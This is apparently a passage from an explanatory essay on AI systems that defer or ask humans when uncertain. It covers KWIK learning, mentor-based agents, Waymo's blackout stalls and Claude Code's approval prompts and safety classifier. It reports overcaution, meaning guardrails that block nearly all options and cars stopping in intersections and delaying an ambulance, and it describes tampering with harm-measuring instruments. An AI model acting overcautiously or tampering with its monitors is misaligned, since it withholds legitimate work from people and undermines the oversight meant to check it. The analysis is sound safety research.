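Li and colleagues originally designed KWIK for agents that explore, not as a safety method. In their example, an agent learning the lowest-cost route through a network assumes that any road of unknown cost has a cost of zero, so that it will try that road. The safeguard instead uses the same "I don't know" to keep the agent off the road until someone has told it the cost.

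### The price of zero mistakes

A system with a million hypotheses can end up deferring 999,999 times. Suppose exactly one of a million compounds is poisonous and the system has one hypothesis for each. It can't be sure of any new compound until it meets the poisonous one, so if that one comes last, the system will have deferred on all the others. This is the worst case; if every answer ruled out half the remaining hypotheses, 20 deferrals would be enough.

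Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum (2010) show in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* that allowing a single mistake reduces the worst case to about 2,000 deferrals. For each input, the system counts the hypotheses that give each of two possible answers. If the smaller group has fewer than 1,000 members (the square root of a million), the system gives the larger group's answer. Otherwise it defers.

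Each deferral then removes at least 1,000 hypotheses, whichever answer turns out to be right, so the system defers at most 1,000 times before its first mistake. If it makes a mistake, the smaller group was right, and fewer than 1,000 hypotheses remain. The system then follows the KWIK procedure, which allows no further mistakes and takes fewer than 1,000 more deferrals. For *N* hypotheses, the total number of deferrals is at most 2√*N*.

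Adjusting the cut-off as the set shrinks lowers this to about √(2*N*), or 1,414. Sayedi and colleagues point out that this is the answer to a well-known puzzle about finding, with two eggs and in as few drops as possible, the highest floor of an *N*-story building from which an egg survives a fall. You can skip floors between drops of the first egg, but after it breaks, you must move up one floor at a time with the second.

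In general, a system allowed *k* mistakes defers at most (*k* + 1) · *N*<sup>1/(*k*+1)</sup> times, where *N* is the number of hypotheses. The system can also never defer and always follow the majority of the hypotheses. Each mistake then removes at least half of them, so with a million hypotheses it makes at most about 20 mistakes.

| Permitted mistakes | Most deferrals with a million hypotheses |
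|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 |
| 1 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 300 |
| 5 | 60 |
| About 20 | 0 |

A KWIK system learns the correct answer only after it defers, whereas Sayedi and colleagues assume that the system learns it after every prediction, including the wrong ones. That assumption is reasonable for a weather forecast but not for a compound whose harm takes 20 years to appear. If nobody notices a mistake, the system keeps its wrong hypotheses and can make the same mistake again, so the limit of one mistake no longer holds.

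One permitted mistake can also be the disaster that the safeguard is meant to prevent. In the poison example, a system that is allowed one mistake never has to defer. It saves up to 999,999 questions by calling every compound harmless until it is wrong, but its one mistake is approving the poison, the only compound it needed to reject.

For a general set of a million hypotheses, allowing one mistake saves up to 998,000 deferrals. If each deferral takes $10 of someone's time, the mistake is worth allowing when it costs less than about $10 million, which would include a spoiled batch of fragrance but not a poisoned water supply. Further mistakes save much less. The second saves 1,700 deferrals, and going from five to 20 saves only 60, or four per mistake.

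Developers may be able to choose which kind of mistake the system makes. Sayedi and colleagues give a method for problems such as identifying toxic mixtures. A mixture is toxic if it contains any toxic ingredient, and nobody knows at first which of 40 ingredients are toxic. The system calls a mixture toxic if it contains an ingredient already known to be toxic, and harmless if all its ingredients are known to be harmless. Otherwise, it defers if one ingredient is unknown and calls the mixture toxic if two or more are.

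The only mistake this system can make is a false alarm, which means calling a harmless mixture toxic. Each false alarm shows that at least two ingredients are harmless, and each deferral settles the status of one, so there are at most 20 false alarms, and false alarms and deferrals together never exceed 40. A system that allowed no mistakes of either kind could need more than a million deferrals on the same problem. False alarms are needless abstentions, which reduce usefulness somewhat but poison nobody. However, the system learns that a rejected mixture was harmless only if somebody tests it.

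### A comparison on 1,000 tasks

An example shows what the middle course gains over the typicality rule. Suppose an AI chemist has 1,000 tasks, of which 700 are familiar and go well under any policy. The other 300 are unfamiliar. Its hypotheses disagree on 60 of these and agree on 240, but they all make the same error on four of the 240. The best-fitting hypothesis is right on half of the 60 disputed tasks.

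| Policy | Done correctly | Done wrongly | Not acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typicality rule | 700 | 0 | 300 |
| Ambiguity-based deferral | 936 | 4 | 60 |
| Unchecked extrapolation | 966 | 34 | 0 |

Suppose one wrong act cancels the value of *c* completed tasks. If deferred tasks count as zero, the typicality rule is worth 700 completed tasks and ambiguity-based deferral is worth 936 − 4*c*, so deferral is better only if *c* is less than 59. Unchecked extrapolation gets 30 more tasks right than deferral but also 30 more wrong, so it is better than deferral only if *c* is less than 1.

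The limit of 59 depends heavily on the number of shared errors. With one shared error instead of four, it would be 239, and with 24 it would be 9. Developers can count the tasks on which hypotheses disagree, but they can't count shared errors that way, because tasks with shared errors look just like the ones the system gets right.

The harm from a wrong act is also an average, and rare disasters can dominate it. If one wrong act in 1,000 caused a disaster that outweighed the benefit of 100,000 completed tasks, such disasters would add the equivalent of 100 completed tasks to the average harm, and the typicality rule would be the better policy. Developers could still use ambiguity-based deferral for laboratory tests, where a wrong act does little harm, and keep the typicality rule for releasing new compounds. If people answered the deferred questions, both cautious policies would finish more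 tasks, and the comparison would also depend on the resources spent answering them.

### When the hypotheses disagree about everything

Deferring when hypotheses disagree can become stricter than any ordinary typicality rule if the system considers too many hypotheses. If it considers every possible rule, then for each rule that fits all the training examples, there is another that also fits them and differs only on the new input. The hypotheses then disagree about every input the system has not already seen, however ordinary. The bare list of examples in Yudkowsky's number puzzle had the same effect.

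Daniel Filan raised a version of this problem in the AXRP podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*. Filan wants a high bank balance, but all the evidence also fits a preference for a high balance until the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length and a low one after that. The blockchain gets longer almost every day, so there is always another hypothesis like this. Armstrong's answer was to ignore such reversals unless something in the person's behavior hints at one, just as scientists ignore theories in which a law of nature suddenly flips for no reason.

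This is sensible, but it depends on judging which hypotheses are plausible. A looser standard produces more deferrals, while a stricter one may exclude the correct hypothesis. Computation is another limit. In 2016, Taylor and colleagues knew of efficient KWIK algorithms only for simple sets of hypotheses, such as small finite sets and linear rules with few variables. They listed extending the approach to neural networks as future research.

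### When every hypothesis is wrong

The opposite failure happens when the set of hypotheses leaves out the correct one, which violates the realizability assumption. The hypotheses in the set may then agree on a wrong answer, and the system acts on it with full confidence.

Li and colleagues show how this could happen with an example in which a system has to learn an unknown function. In one group of hypotheses, the answer is the distance from the input to some fixed point, and in another, the answers lie on a straight line. The system learns that the answer is 2 for an input of 2 and 4 for an input of 8. The only fixed point that fits is 4, and the only line that fits is *y* = *x*/3 + 4/3. For an input of 1, the first hypothesis gives 3 and the second gives 5/3, so the system defers, learns that the answer is 3 and discards the line.

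If the system had considered only straight lines, it would have answered 5/3 without deferring. It would also never have found its mistake, because a KWIK system is shown correct answers only after it defers, and with only one line left it has no reason to defer again. Li and colleagues require the limit on deferrals to hold even when the correct hypothesis is not among those the system considers, but in that case the answers need not be accurate. When the system stopped deferring, an overseer could easily conclude, wrongly, that it had learned the task.

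More data may not help either. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, describe a system that watches a fair coin but considers only two hypotheses, each that the coin is biased. If the hypotheses are that it lands heads 60% or 40% of the time, each head multiplies the odds in favor of the first by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. After 144 tosses of a fair coin, heads and tails differ by 12 or more about a third of the time, and the system then favors one of the two wrong hypotheses by at least 129 to 1. As the tosses continue, its confidence keeps swinging between the two hypotheses and eventually exceeds any level short of complete certainty in each.

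*Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning* (Szita and Szepesvári, 2011) relaxes the assumption that one of the hypotheses is exactly right. According to Taylor and colleagues, this handles some cases but has severe limits. Even for linear rules, the number of answers that people must supply can grow exponentially with the number of variables. If it doubled with each variable, 40 variables would require about a trillion answers.

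Taylor and colleagues also consider conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible answers that contains the right one about 95% of the time. This guarantee holds even without a correct hypothesis, as long as future inputs statistically resemble past ones. It would fail if, for example, the Soviets started disguising their tanks once the classifier was in use. The researchers also consider 95% too low when even one error could be very harmful, since it allows about 50 errors in every 1,000 answers.

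### Unanimous prediction

Developers can avoid constant disagreement by considering only a narrow family of hypotheses. Khani, Rinard and Liang (2016), in *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings*, did this for a system that turns English questions into database queries. They assumed that each word always contributes the same parts to a query. A system that has seen correct queries for "cities in Iowa", "cities in Ohio" and "area of Iowa" can then work out "area of Ohio" by adding the second and third queries and subtracting the first. Every hypothesis in the family that fits the examples gives this result, so the system can answer a question it has never seen.

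The system has to check only two hypotheses, even if infinitely many fit the examples. It picks the two at random in a way that gives them zero chance of agreeing on a question if any hypotheses in the family disagree about it. This guarantee holds even if an adversary picks the questions, as long as the family contains the correct hypothesis.

Khani and colleagues tested unanimous prediction on GeoQuery, a standard set of 880 questions about US geography, with 600 for training and 280 for testing. All its answers were correct, and it recovered the full query for 59% of the test questions. The best existing system answered 91.1% correctly, which is about 255 right and 25 wrong, compared with 165 right and none wrong for unanimous prediction. Unanimous prediction is therefore better if one wrong answer does more harm than about 3.6 right answers do good. Khani and colleagues warn that the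 two results are not quite comparable, because the builders of the other systems did more to tailor them to the data.

The method made no mistakes even though its assumptions don't hold for real English. "Largest" means one thing for a river and another for a city, so the researchers used pairs of words instead of single words. They also removed training examples that did not fit. The result is encouraging, but 280 questions from one narrow subject are weak evidence of how often a broader system would be confidently wrong.

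Adding hypotheses normally makes disagreement more common, but developers can't simply make the set as small as possible to raise coverage, because a small set may not fit the data. Khani and colleagues got a better fit on GeoQuery when they allowed a word to remove a part from a query as well as add one. One part appears in every query except those for questions containing a proper noun, and the smaller set of hypotheses could not express that exception.

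Errors in the training data reduce coverage too. If the system allows for a few wrong training answers without knowing which ones, more hypotheses remain possible and they agree on fewer questions. In tests on artificial data, all the answers it gave were still correct.

### Concept extrapolation

A system with broad goals can't rely on a small, hand-made set of hypotheses. Armstrong instead proposes generating new interpretations when the world stops matching the old ones. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) describes this as extending a concept, feature or goal beyond the context that defined it.

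In Armstrong's main example, a system learns from pictures of smiling people with "happy" written on them and unsmiling people with "sad" written on them. It doesn't need to distinguish the expression from the text until it encounters a smiling face marked "sad". It should then produce two interpretations of its label, one based on expressions and one based on words, and a person can say which is right. The answer settles the goal for all later pictures as well as this one, so asking is a good use of the person's time.

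Armstrong's company, Aligned AI, published a benchmark based on this example. An algorithm receives labeled pictures in which face and text always match, and unlabeled pictures in which they sometimes conflict, and has to learn both classifications. When one in ten unlabeled pictures had a conflict, the company's method reached 92.5% accuracy on a test where mostly random behavior can reach 75%. This shows that software can find the second interpretation in an easy case, where the designers already knew there were two.

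The number of interpretations is usually much larger. On AXRP, Armstrong gave the example of pictures of two zeros or two ones, with one digit above the other. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a system could also classify the pictures by any curve of either digit. Armstrong's solution is to use unlabeled data to narrow the choice. Seeing many pictures of a zero above a one gives the system a reason to separate top from bottom, but not the left half of a zero from the right half. This keeps the number of hypotheses manageable, but it depends on the system seeing the relevant conflict before it has to act.

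When nobody is available to answer, Armstrong suggests a conservative mixture of the candidates, for example by adding the logarithms of their rewards. Suppose a system has learned from videos of happy people and can't tell whether its goal is happy people or videos of them. It spends a share *s* of its budget on people and the rest on videos, which are 1,000 times cheaper. If it simply added the two rewards, it would spend everything on videos. With logarithms, it maximizes

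log(*s*) + log(1,000 · (1 − *s*)).

The factor of 1,000 only adds a constant, so the best value of *s* is one half. Spending nothing on people would make the total minus infinity. The system wastes half its budget on videos but still makes people happy.

The mixture becomes less useful as the number of candidates grows. With 1,000 candidates that each specify a different goal, the same calculation gives the correct one a thousandth of the budget. The mixture also fails when candidates specify opposite goals, as in Filan's example of the bank balance. Armstrong calls it a placeholder more than a full method. He expects experiments to show how hard extrapolation is, because theory alone can produce both easy and impossible cases. A complete method is still a research goal. *Value generalisation Theory of Change* (Armstrong, 2026) lists solutions to the problem's three components among the outputs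 a small research team would aim for.

### A cautious but plausible hypothesis

A system can weigh hypotheses by how plausible they are instead of counting them all equally. Bengio and colleagues compare the hypotheses to a committee of wise people with different theories about the world. One of them is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee votes on whether an action is harmful, the correct member may be in the minority. Listening only to the most worried member is safe, but it gives a veto to someone whose theory may be very implausible. As a compromise, Bengio and colleagues look for a theory that is both cautious and plausible.

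Bengio and colleagues' first method gives each theory a plausibility based on how likely it seemed at the start and how well it has predicted the data. The method multiplies that plausibility by the theory's estimate of the probability of harm, picks the theory with the highest product and uses that theory's estimate. They prove that once the system has enough data, this estimate is at least as high as the true probability of harm. The proof assumes that one of the theories is correct and that the observations are independent draws from a fixed source.

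The second method does not assume independent draws. It ranks the theories from most to least plausible and keeps each one whose plausibility is at least α times the combined plausibility of itself and all those above it. It then uses the highest estimate of harm among the theories it kept.

Suppose there are three theories about whether a new compound is dangerous. The first is 90% plausible and implies a 1% chance of harm. The second is 9% plausible and implies a 50% chance of harm, and the third is 1% plausible and implies that harm is certain.

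| Method | Estimated probability of harm |
|---|---|
| Average, weighted by plausibility | 6.4% |
| Highest product of plausibility and harm | 50% |
| Second method, α = 0.2 | 1% |
| Second method, α = 0.05 | 50% |
| Second method, α = 0.005 | 100% |

A system that rejected any action with more than a 10% chance of harm would make the compound if it used the average or an α of 0.2, and refuse otherwise. Lowering α makes the system more cautious. At 1, it relies only on the most plausible theory and extrapolates unchecked, while near 0, almost any theory can block an action.

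The guarantee requires a very low α. For the correct theory to stay in the set with a probability of at least 1 − δ, α must be below δ times the theory's initial plausibility. With 1,024 theories that start out equally plausible and a 95% guarantee, α must be below about 0.00005.

Bengio and colleagues tested both methods in a simple game with that many theories. An agent chooses among 10 options in each of up to 25 rounds. Each option has 10 features that are either present or absent, and a hidden list determines which features earn a reward. The agent learns the list from noisy rewards. But if a reward exceeds a certain level, the game explodes and ends, so the options with the highest rewards are also the most dangerous. A guardrail blocks any option whose estimated probability of exploding is above a threshold, and the game also ends if the guardrail blocks every option.

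Over 10,000 games per setting, the second method with α near 0 rejected almost every option, which led to few explosions but little reward. With α near 1, it rejected few options and explosions were frequent. Reward was usually higher, but at a threshold of 10% the explosions came so early that reward began to fall. At intermediate values of α, the method did sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse than simply averaging the theories. The first method was about as cautious as the second with a low α.

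A threshold that seems low for a single round can allow a high risk over many rounds. An agent that took a 10% risk of an explosion in each of 25 rounds would have a 93% chance of an explosion. Even a guardrail with access to the true probabilities allowed many explosions at the 10% threshold, though it allowed almost none when the threshold was low enough.

These results are a warning about usefulness, because settings low enough for the guarantee probably blocked nearly everything even under favorable conditions. The correct theory was always in the set, and the set was small enough for the computer to check every member. But the game was unusually hard in one way, since it was designed so that the best options were the dangerous ones. Where the most valuable actions are mostly safe, the same guardrail might reduce usefulness much less.

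A low α has one advantage over averaging. One theory may predict when harm happens, while another predicts when the system's instruments record harm. As long as the instruments work, no amount of data can distinguish the two theories. If someone tampers with the instruments, the records favor the wrong theory. With a low enough α, the system keeps both theories until the first act of tampering, and the guardrail can block that act if the correct theory counts tampering as harm.

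Bengio and colleagues list overcaution first among the problems they leave open. Some simple theories that fit all of the system's data may still imply that harmless actions are harmful, however much data it has. They suggest having a mentor demonstrate harmless behavior, which would give the system evidence against such theories but take up the mentor's time.

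## What it costs to ask a human

Asking a mentor can resolve a case where the system's hypotheses conflict, but only if the mentor knows the answer and gives it in time. Each question also takes some of the mentor's attention, so a system that asks too often may be little more useful than one that abstains.

### Heaven or Hell

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) uses the "Heaven or Hell" problem to explain why an agent needs a mentor. An agent has two actions it has never tried. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent has no way to tell them apart and can't undo its choice, so no algorithm can guarantee a good result. Liaw and Plaut's agent, which had no mentor, was in a similar position when every input was far from anything familiar.

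An agent with a mentor doesn't have to learn by trial and error. When it asks for help, the mentor shows what they would do in the current state, and the agent copies them. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a human doctor who oversees AI surgeons and takes over in tricky situations.

The agent still has to decide when to ask, because it will hardly ever meet exactly the same state twice. Plaut and colleagues assume that an action the mentor chose in one state is nearly as good in a similar one. Reusing it costs at most *L* times the distance between the two states. At each step, the agent does the following:

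1. It uses a learning method, trained on the mentor's past answers, to propose an action.
2. Among the unfamiliar states it has already asked about, it finds the nearest one in which the mentor chose that same action.
3. If that state is farther away than a threshold ε, it asks the mentor and copies the answer.
4. Otherwise it takes the proposed action, but sometimes asks anyway, at random, to keep improving the learning method.

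This agent asks its mentor when a state is unfamiliar, rather than when hypotheses conflict, so it shows how the typicality rule works if an agent asks instead of abstaining. It adds one refinement to the rule by looking for a precedent for the action as well as the state. For example, a robot in a well-known kitchen would still ask before doing something its mentor had never done in a similar state.

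Plaut and colleagues prove that over *T* steps, with states described by *n* numbers, the agent's expected regret is at most on the order of

*L* · *T*<sup>(2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2)</sup> · (*d* ln *T* + 1/σ),

and its expected number of questions is at most on the order of

*T*<sup>(2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2)</sup> · (*d* + 1/σ + E[*D*<sup>*n*</sup>]).

Regret here is the reward the agent loses compared with a mentor who starts from the same state. The VC dimension *d* measures how varied the mentor's possible policies are, and *D* is the greatest distance between any two states the agent visits. σ lies between 0 and 1, and is lower when the environment can concentrate on difficult states. Both bounds grow more slowly than *T*, so the average loss per step and the share of steps on which the agent asks a question shrink toward zero as *T* grows.

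The proof has to limit the total chance of a disaster over the whole run, not just the average chance per step. An agent that falls into Hell near the start loses reward at every later step, so a 1% chance of falling in can reduce the expected total reward by up to 1%.

How quickly the questions become less frequent depends heavily on the number of dimensions, *n*. The expected number of random questions is exactly *T*<sup>(2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2)</sup>, and the algorithm may ask more when a state is unfamiliar.

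| Dimensions | Exponent | Random questions in a million steps | Share of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | About 31,600 | 3.2% |
| 10 | 21/22 | About 534,000 | 53% |
| 100 | 201/202 | About 934,000 | 93% |

Over a million steps, if each answer takes a minute, the mentor spends about 530 hours on the random questions in one dimension and 8,900 hours, or more than four working years, in ten. To bring the random questions down to one step in 20, the agent needs 160,000 steps in one dimension and about 4 × 10<sup>28</sup> in ten. If *L*, *d*, σ and the hidden constant all equal 1, the regret bound for a million steps is about 470,000 in one dimension and 7.9 million in ten. The second figure is higher than the most an agent can lose over that many steps, which is a million.

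Research makes this worse by moving into new territory, which increases *D*. In ten dimensions, doubling the spread of states multiplies *D*<sup>*n*</sup> by 1,024.

Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are "only barely sublinear" when *n* is large, and say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. They expect starting with past data would help a great deal, because their agent begins with no knowledge and learns only by asking. They also assume the agent can measure distances between states perfectly, which amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs. Real detectors miss some of these inputs, and the agent won't ask for help when that happens.

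An AI system can ask for help less and less often only if the mentor's behavior follows a pattern simple enough to learn. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, show that without such a pattern, an algorithm must either keep asking constantly or, in the worst case, be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. This holds even if the mentor could avoid catastrophe with certainty.

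### The mentor as a ceiling

The 2025 theorem guarantees only that the agent will do about as well as its mentor, who may be far from the best. The agent never sees its rewards, so it has no evidence that the mentor is choosing badly. If a human chemist mentor finds a useful compound in one attempt out of 100, the theorem guarantees roughly the same rate for an AI chemist. That could still be valuable, because developers can run many copies of the AI day and night, but the theorem doesn't guarantee discoveries that the mentor couldn't make.

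Cohen and Hutter propose a different compromise in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. Their agent ranks its models of the world by plausibility and takes them from the top until they cover a set share β of its belief, such as 95%. It then chooses the plan with the best worst-case value across those models. To decide whether to ask the mentor, it draws one model of the world and one of the mentor at random from its beliefs. It defers if these models imply that the mentor would beat the worst-case value of the agent's plan by more than a random margin, or if every plan might earn nothing.

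In the long run this agent does at least as well as its mentor, and its chance of asking falls to zero. If β is close enough to 1, it also probably never causes an event that has never happened before. The proof pairs the true model of the world with a second model that makes identical predictions until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever, so no earlier observation can distinguish the two. As long as the agent still considers the second model, the worst-case value of causing the event is zero, so the agent does something else or defers to the mentor.

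A strong guarantee requires extreme pessimism. If the twin starts with a thousandth of the agent's belief, β must be at least 0.99999 to keep the chance of causing the event below 1%.

The result is attractive because developers don't have to define which events are bad, but this means it also covers good ones. The first use of a new kind of medicine is as unprecedented as the first release of a new kind of poison. The mentor can still take the first step, which gives the agent a precedent to build on. A very pessimistic AI chemist could therefore improve on human breakthroughs but would leave the breakthroughs themselves to people. A lower β allows more novelty, both good and bad.

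The agent can beat its mentor without doing anything new. In Cohen and Hutter's example, a mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads, which earns 1, and tails, which earns 1/2. The mentor averages 0.75, and they prove that the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time. They also suggest informally that people very often miss patterns that their own observations make 99% certain, and that such an agent could use these patterns. However, the full agent requires far too much computation to run, and the guarantees about its performance don't include a time limit.

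Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, proves that an agent can approach the best possible policy even with a mediocre advisor. The advisor must never take an action that destroys long-term value, and in every state must have a probability above some small ε of taking a best action.

Kosoy's agent picks one of its hypotheses at random, weighted by probability, and works out the best action under that hypothesis. It takes the action only if the advisor would sometimes take it too under every hypothesis the agent still considers. Otherwise it delegates the step to the advisor. This makes it closer to ambiguity-based deferral than the agent that asks about unfamiliar states is.

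It also delegates less often. Over a horizon of *T* steps, the number of delegations grows like *T*<sup>1/4</sup> and regret like *T*<sup>3/4</sup>. For a million steps, these terms are about 32 and 31,600, but other factors multiply them. The regret bound also grows with the number of hypotheses to the power 1.5, so with ten hypotheses and a hidden constant of 1, it exceeds all the reward available in a million steps. The proof also allows only a finite number of hypotheses, states and actions.

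| Agent | When it asks | What the proof guarantees | What this implies for discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaut and colleagues | No similar precedent for the action, plus random checks | About the mentor's performance | The agent extends the mentor's habits to similar cases |
| Cohen and Hutter | The mentor might do much better than the agent's worst case | At least the mentor's performance in the long run | The mentor has to go first |
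| Kosoy | Some hypothesis implies that the advisor would never take the action | Nearly the best possible performance | The advisor must sometimes take the best action by chance |

Kosoy's conditions would cover a move like AlphaGo's move 37, which a human had perhaps one chance in 10,000 of playing. But the bound on delegations grows with 1/ε to the power 3/4, so when there are few possible actions, it is about 180 times higher for a one-in-10,000 action than for a one-in-ten action. The proof doesn't cover ideas that no human would ever try. In a new field, it may also be impossible to find an advisor who takes only safe actions, a condition that the chemists who introduced chlorofluorocarbons would not have met.

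### The San Francisco blackout

In all three models, the mentor answers at once. A power failure in San Francisco showed what can happen when that assumption fails.

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic signals went dark. Waymo's account of the day, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, explains that the company's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests for confirmation came at once that they created a backlog. In a filing to California's regulator, Waymo counted 829 cars that spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., and said that a car that has requested help waits until a remote assistant deals with the request.

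The Voice of San Francisco reported the sequence of events from a March 2026 city hearing. Early in the outage, the cars handled dark intersections without many problems. By evening they had encountered many more dark intersections, and so many cars were sending requests for help that answers slowed and some cars stayed stopped in the middle of intersections. Waymo did not stop the service immediately because it wanted passengers to finish their trips, and PG&E's estimates of when power would return proved too optimistic. Eventually Waymo suspended all rides and took the cars off the streets.

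*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials cited nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, lists at least 63 cases in which people had to retrieve a car manually. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire itself. City staff also had trouble reaching Waymo, and one spent 53 minutes on hold.

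Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The cars stopped and asked when unsure, as their designers intended.

Waymo responded by making its cars request confirmation less often. It said it had introduced the requests out of caution when its service was young, and was now adjusting them to a larger fleet. Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, told the hearing that the company can now notify the whole fleet of a regional outage, so that cars at dark signals "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". This suggests that Waymo considers many of the requests needless, and that the cars could have crossed safely without an answer.

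That instruction helps with blackouts, but the next emergency may be different. In November 2026, Waymo paused its San Francisco service again after several cars got stuck on flooded streets during a storm (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes cars in 15 US cities that keep running into situations they have no script for.

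An emergency can also cut a system off from the human it would ask for help. The blackout disrupted cellular networks as well as traffic signals, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, points out that the cars could not have received any help if all wireless links had failed. He also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. In such a jam, human assistants may have to free particular cars first, so handling each car's question separately can cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone would.

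### When every system asks at once

Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, according to The Voice of San Francisco. To see why a blackout is much harder than ordinary traffic, suppose 70 assistants look after 800 cars and each question takes one minute to answer.

Suppose that on a normal day each car requests help about once an hour, independently of the others. On average, about 13 assistants would be busy at any moment, and 25 would be enough more than 99% of the time, so 70 is more than enough.

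Suppose each car drives for only three minutes between questions during the blackout. Waymo would need 200 assistants to answer every question immediately. With 70, it can answer 70 questions a minute, so each car gets an answer once every 11.4 minutes on average. The car spends three of those minutes driving, one getting its answer and 7.4 waiting for an assistant. About 590 of the 800 cars are standing still at any moment.

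If the blackout lasts ten hours, it barely changes the long-run average, because it adds about 42,000 questions to the seven million that the cars ask in a normal year, an increase of 0.6%. The theorems limit the total number of questions or their long-run rate, so a system could meet those limits and still fail during the blackout, when it matters most. Staffing for the worst day would mean paying for 200 assistants when 13 are usually busy, unless the company could call in extra people at short notice.

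Sharing one answer among many cars takes less human time than answering each car separately. In the blackout, hundreds of cars were sending nearly the same question, and one person's decision about dark traffic signals could have answered most of them. Waymo's new message to the fleet works this way. But a shared answer can spread a mistake to 800 cars at once, so it deserves more care than an assistant can give in a minute.

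Many copies of an AI chemist could cause the same kind of surge. If a supplier shipped a contaminated solvent to every laboratory, all the copies would see strange readings and ask about them on the same morning. Unlike cars in traffic, most could safely wait for an answer, but a copy with a reaction under way might not have time.

### Approving without reading

Even when people answer promptly, they may not think about the question. In manual mode, Claude Code, a tool that writes and runs software, asks users for permission before many kinds of action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these prompts. The high rate alone doesn't show that users were careless, because most of the commands were probably safe and routine.

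Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An automated classifier stopped 937 of the same commands (89%). The classifier blocks actions that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

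The classifier stopped 937 commands, 800 of which testers had approved. Testers stopped six that the classifier had allowed, so adding their refusals to the classifier's would have raised the total only to 943. A person who saw far fewer prompts might do better, but the testers missed about five out of six dangerous commands even early in their sessions.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results. It published them in announcing that the classifier would replace manual approval as the default, a change it promotes as a way to let Claude work unattended for longer. The testers also had less reason to be careful than people working on their own projects. A high catch rate alone doesn't make a good safeguard, since a classifier that blocked everything would catch 100%. At Gusto, a payroll company that uses the tool, the classifier blocked something in about 10% of sessions, which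 suggests that it doesn't stop most work.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, possibly based on the task.

The prompts were mostly about routine actions, so the data are weak evidence of how carefully an expert would consider a rare question about something new. They are more relevant to a system that asks many needless questions. At the usual threshold, which flags 5% of familiar inputs, a typicality rule would produce about ten needless questions in a 200-step plan of ordinary work, and the mentor might be approving everything by the time a dangerous step came up.

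People seem to review larger decisions more carefully. When Claude presented a whole plan for approval, users rejected it 39% of the time. Some of those rejections were probably about taste or efficiency rather than danger, but they show that people were reading the plans. Developers may get more from a mentor by asking about one plan with its unusual steps marked than about 200 separate steps.

### Irrelevant questions

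Ambiguity-based deferral avoids questions about inputs that are merely unfamiliar, but it can still waste a mentor's time on differences that don't matter. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) imagines a system that learns what to value from examples of happy people and of people suffering. The examples leave open whether the people must have brains or could be mechanical puppets that act happy, and also whether wind or altitude matters. The system might spend its first week asking about wind patterns and its second asking about elevation, and not ask about brains until long after its programmers had lost interest.

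The KWIK limit on deferrals doesn't prevent excessive questions, because it allows one question for every wrong hypothesis, however implausible. Suppose a system has 10,000 irrelevant differences to ask about and one that matters. If it asks in random order and each answer takes a minute, a person will spend about 83 hours on average answering irrelevant questions before reaching the important one.

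A system that asks first about whatever has the highest stakes still has to judge those stakes by its own hypotheses. Under the hypothesis that happiness counts only in light winds, for example, wind matters enormously. People can dismiss that hypothesis at once because they already know a great deal about what others care about.

Soares suggests giving the system some of that knowledge. A system with a good model of its operators may already have the information to predict that they care more about brains than about the wind, but designing it to use that information correctly is an unsolved problem. If the model were wrong, the system could also filter out the question its operators most needed to hear. Soares also suggests studying how people learn concepts from only a few examples without asking about irrelevant details such as the wind.

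### Questions beyond the mentor's knowledge

A remote assistant can easily judge whether a car should cross an empty intersection, but a chemist may have no idea whether an untried catalyst is safe, even with plenty of time to think.

In the earlier example of 1,000 tasks, the AI chemist left undone the 60 tasks on which its hypotheses disagreed. If a mentor answers all 60 questions and is right 90% of the time, the system completes 54 more tasks correctly and six wrongly. Asking is then better than abstaining only if one wrong act cancels the value of fewer than nine completed tasks. If the mentor is right 99% of the time, that limit rises to 99. If the mentor is only guessing, half the answers are wrong and the limit falls to 1, the same as when unchecked extrapolation decided those tasks. If the system followed a typicality rule and asked instead of abstaining, the mentor would face 300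 questions, including 240 on which the hypotheses already agree.

A careful mentor who doesn't know the answer will probably say no. That is safe, but the system then abstains from the work that nobody understands yet, and the mentor has still spent time on the question.

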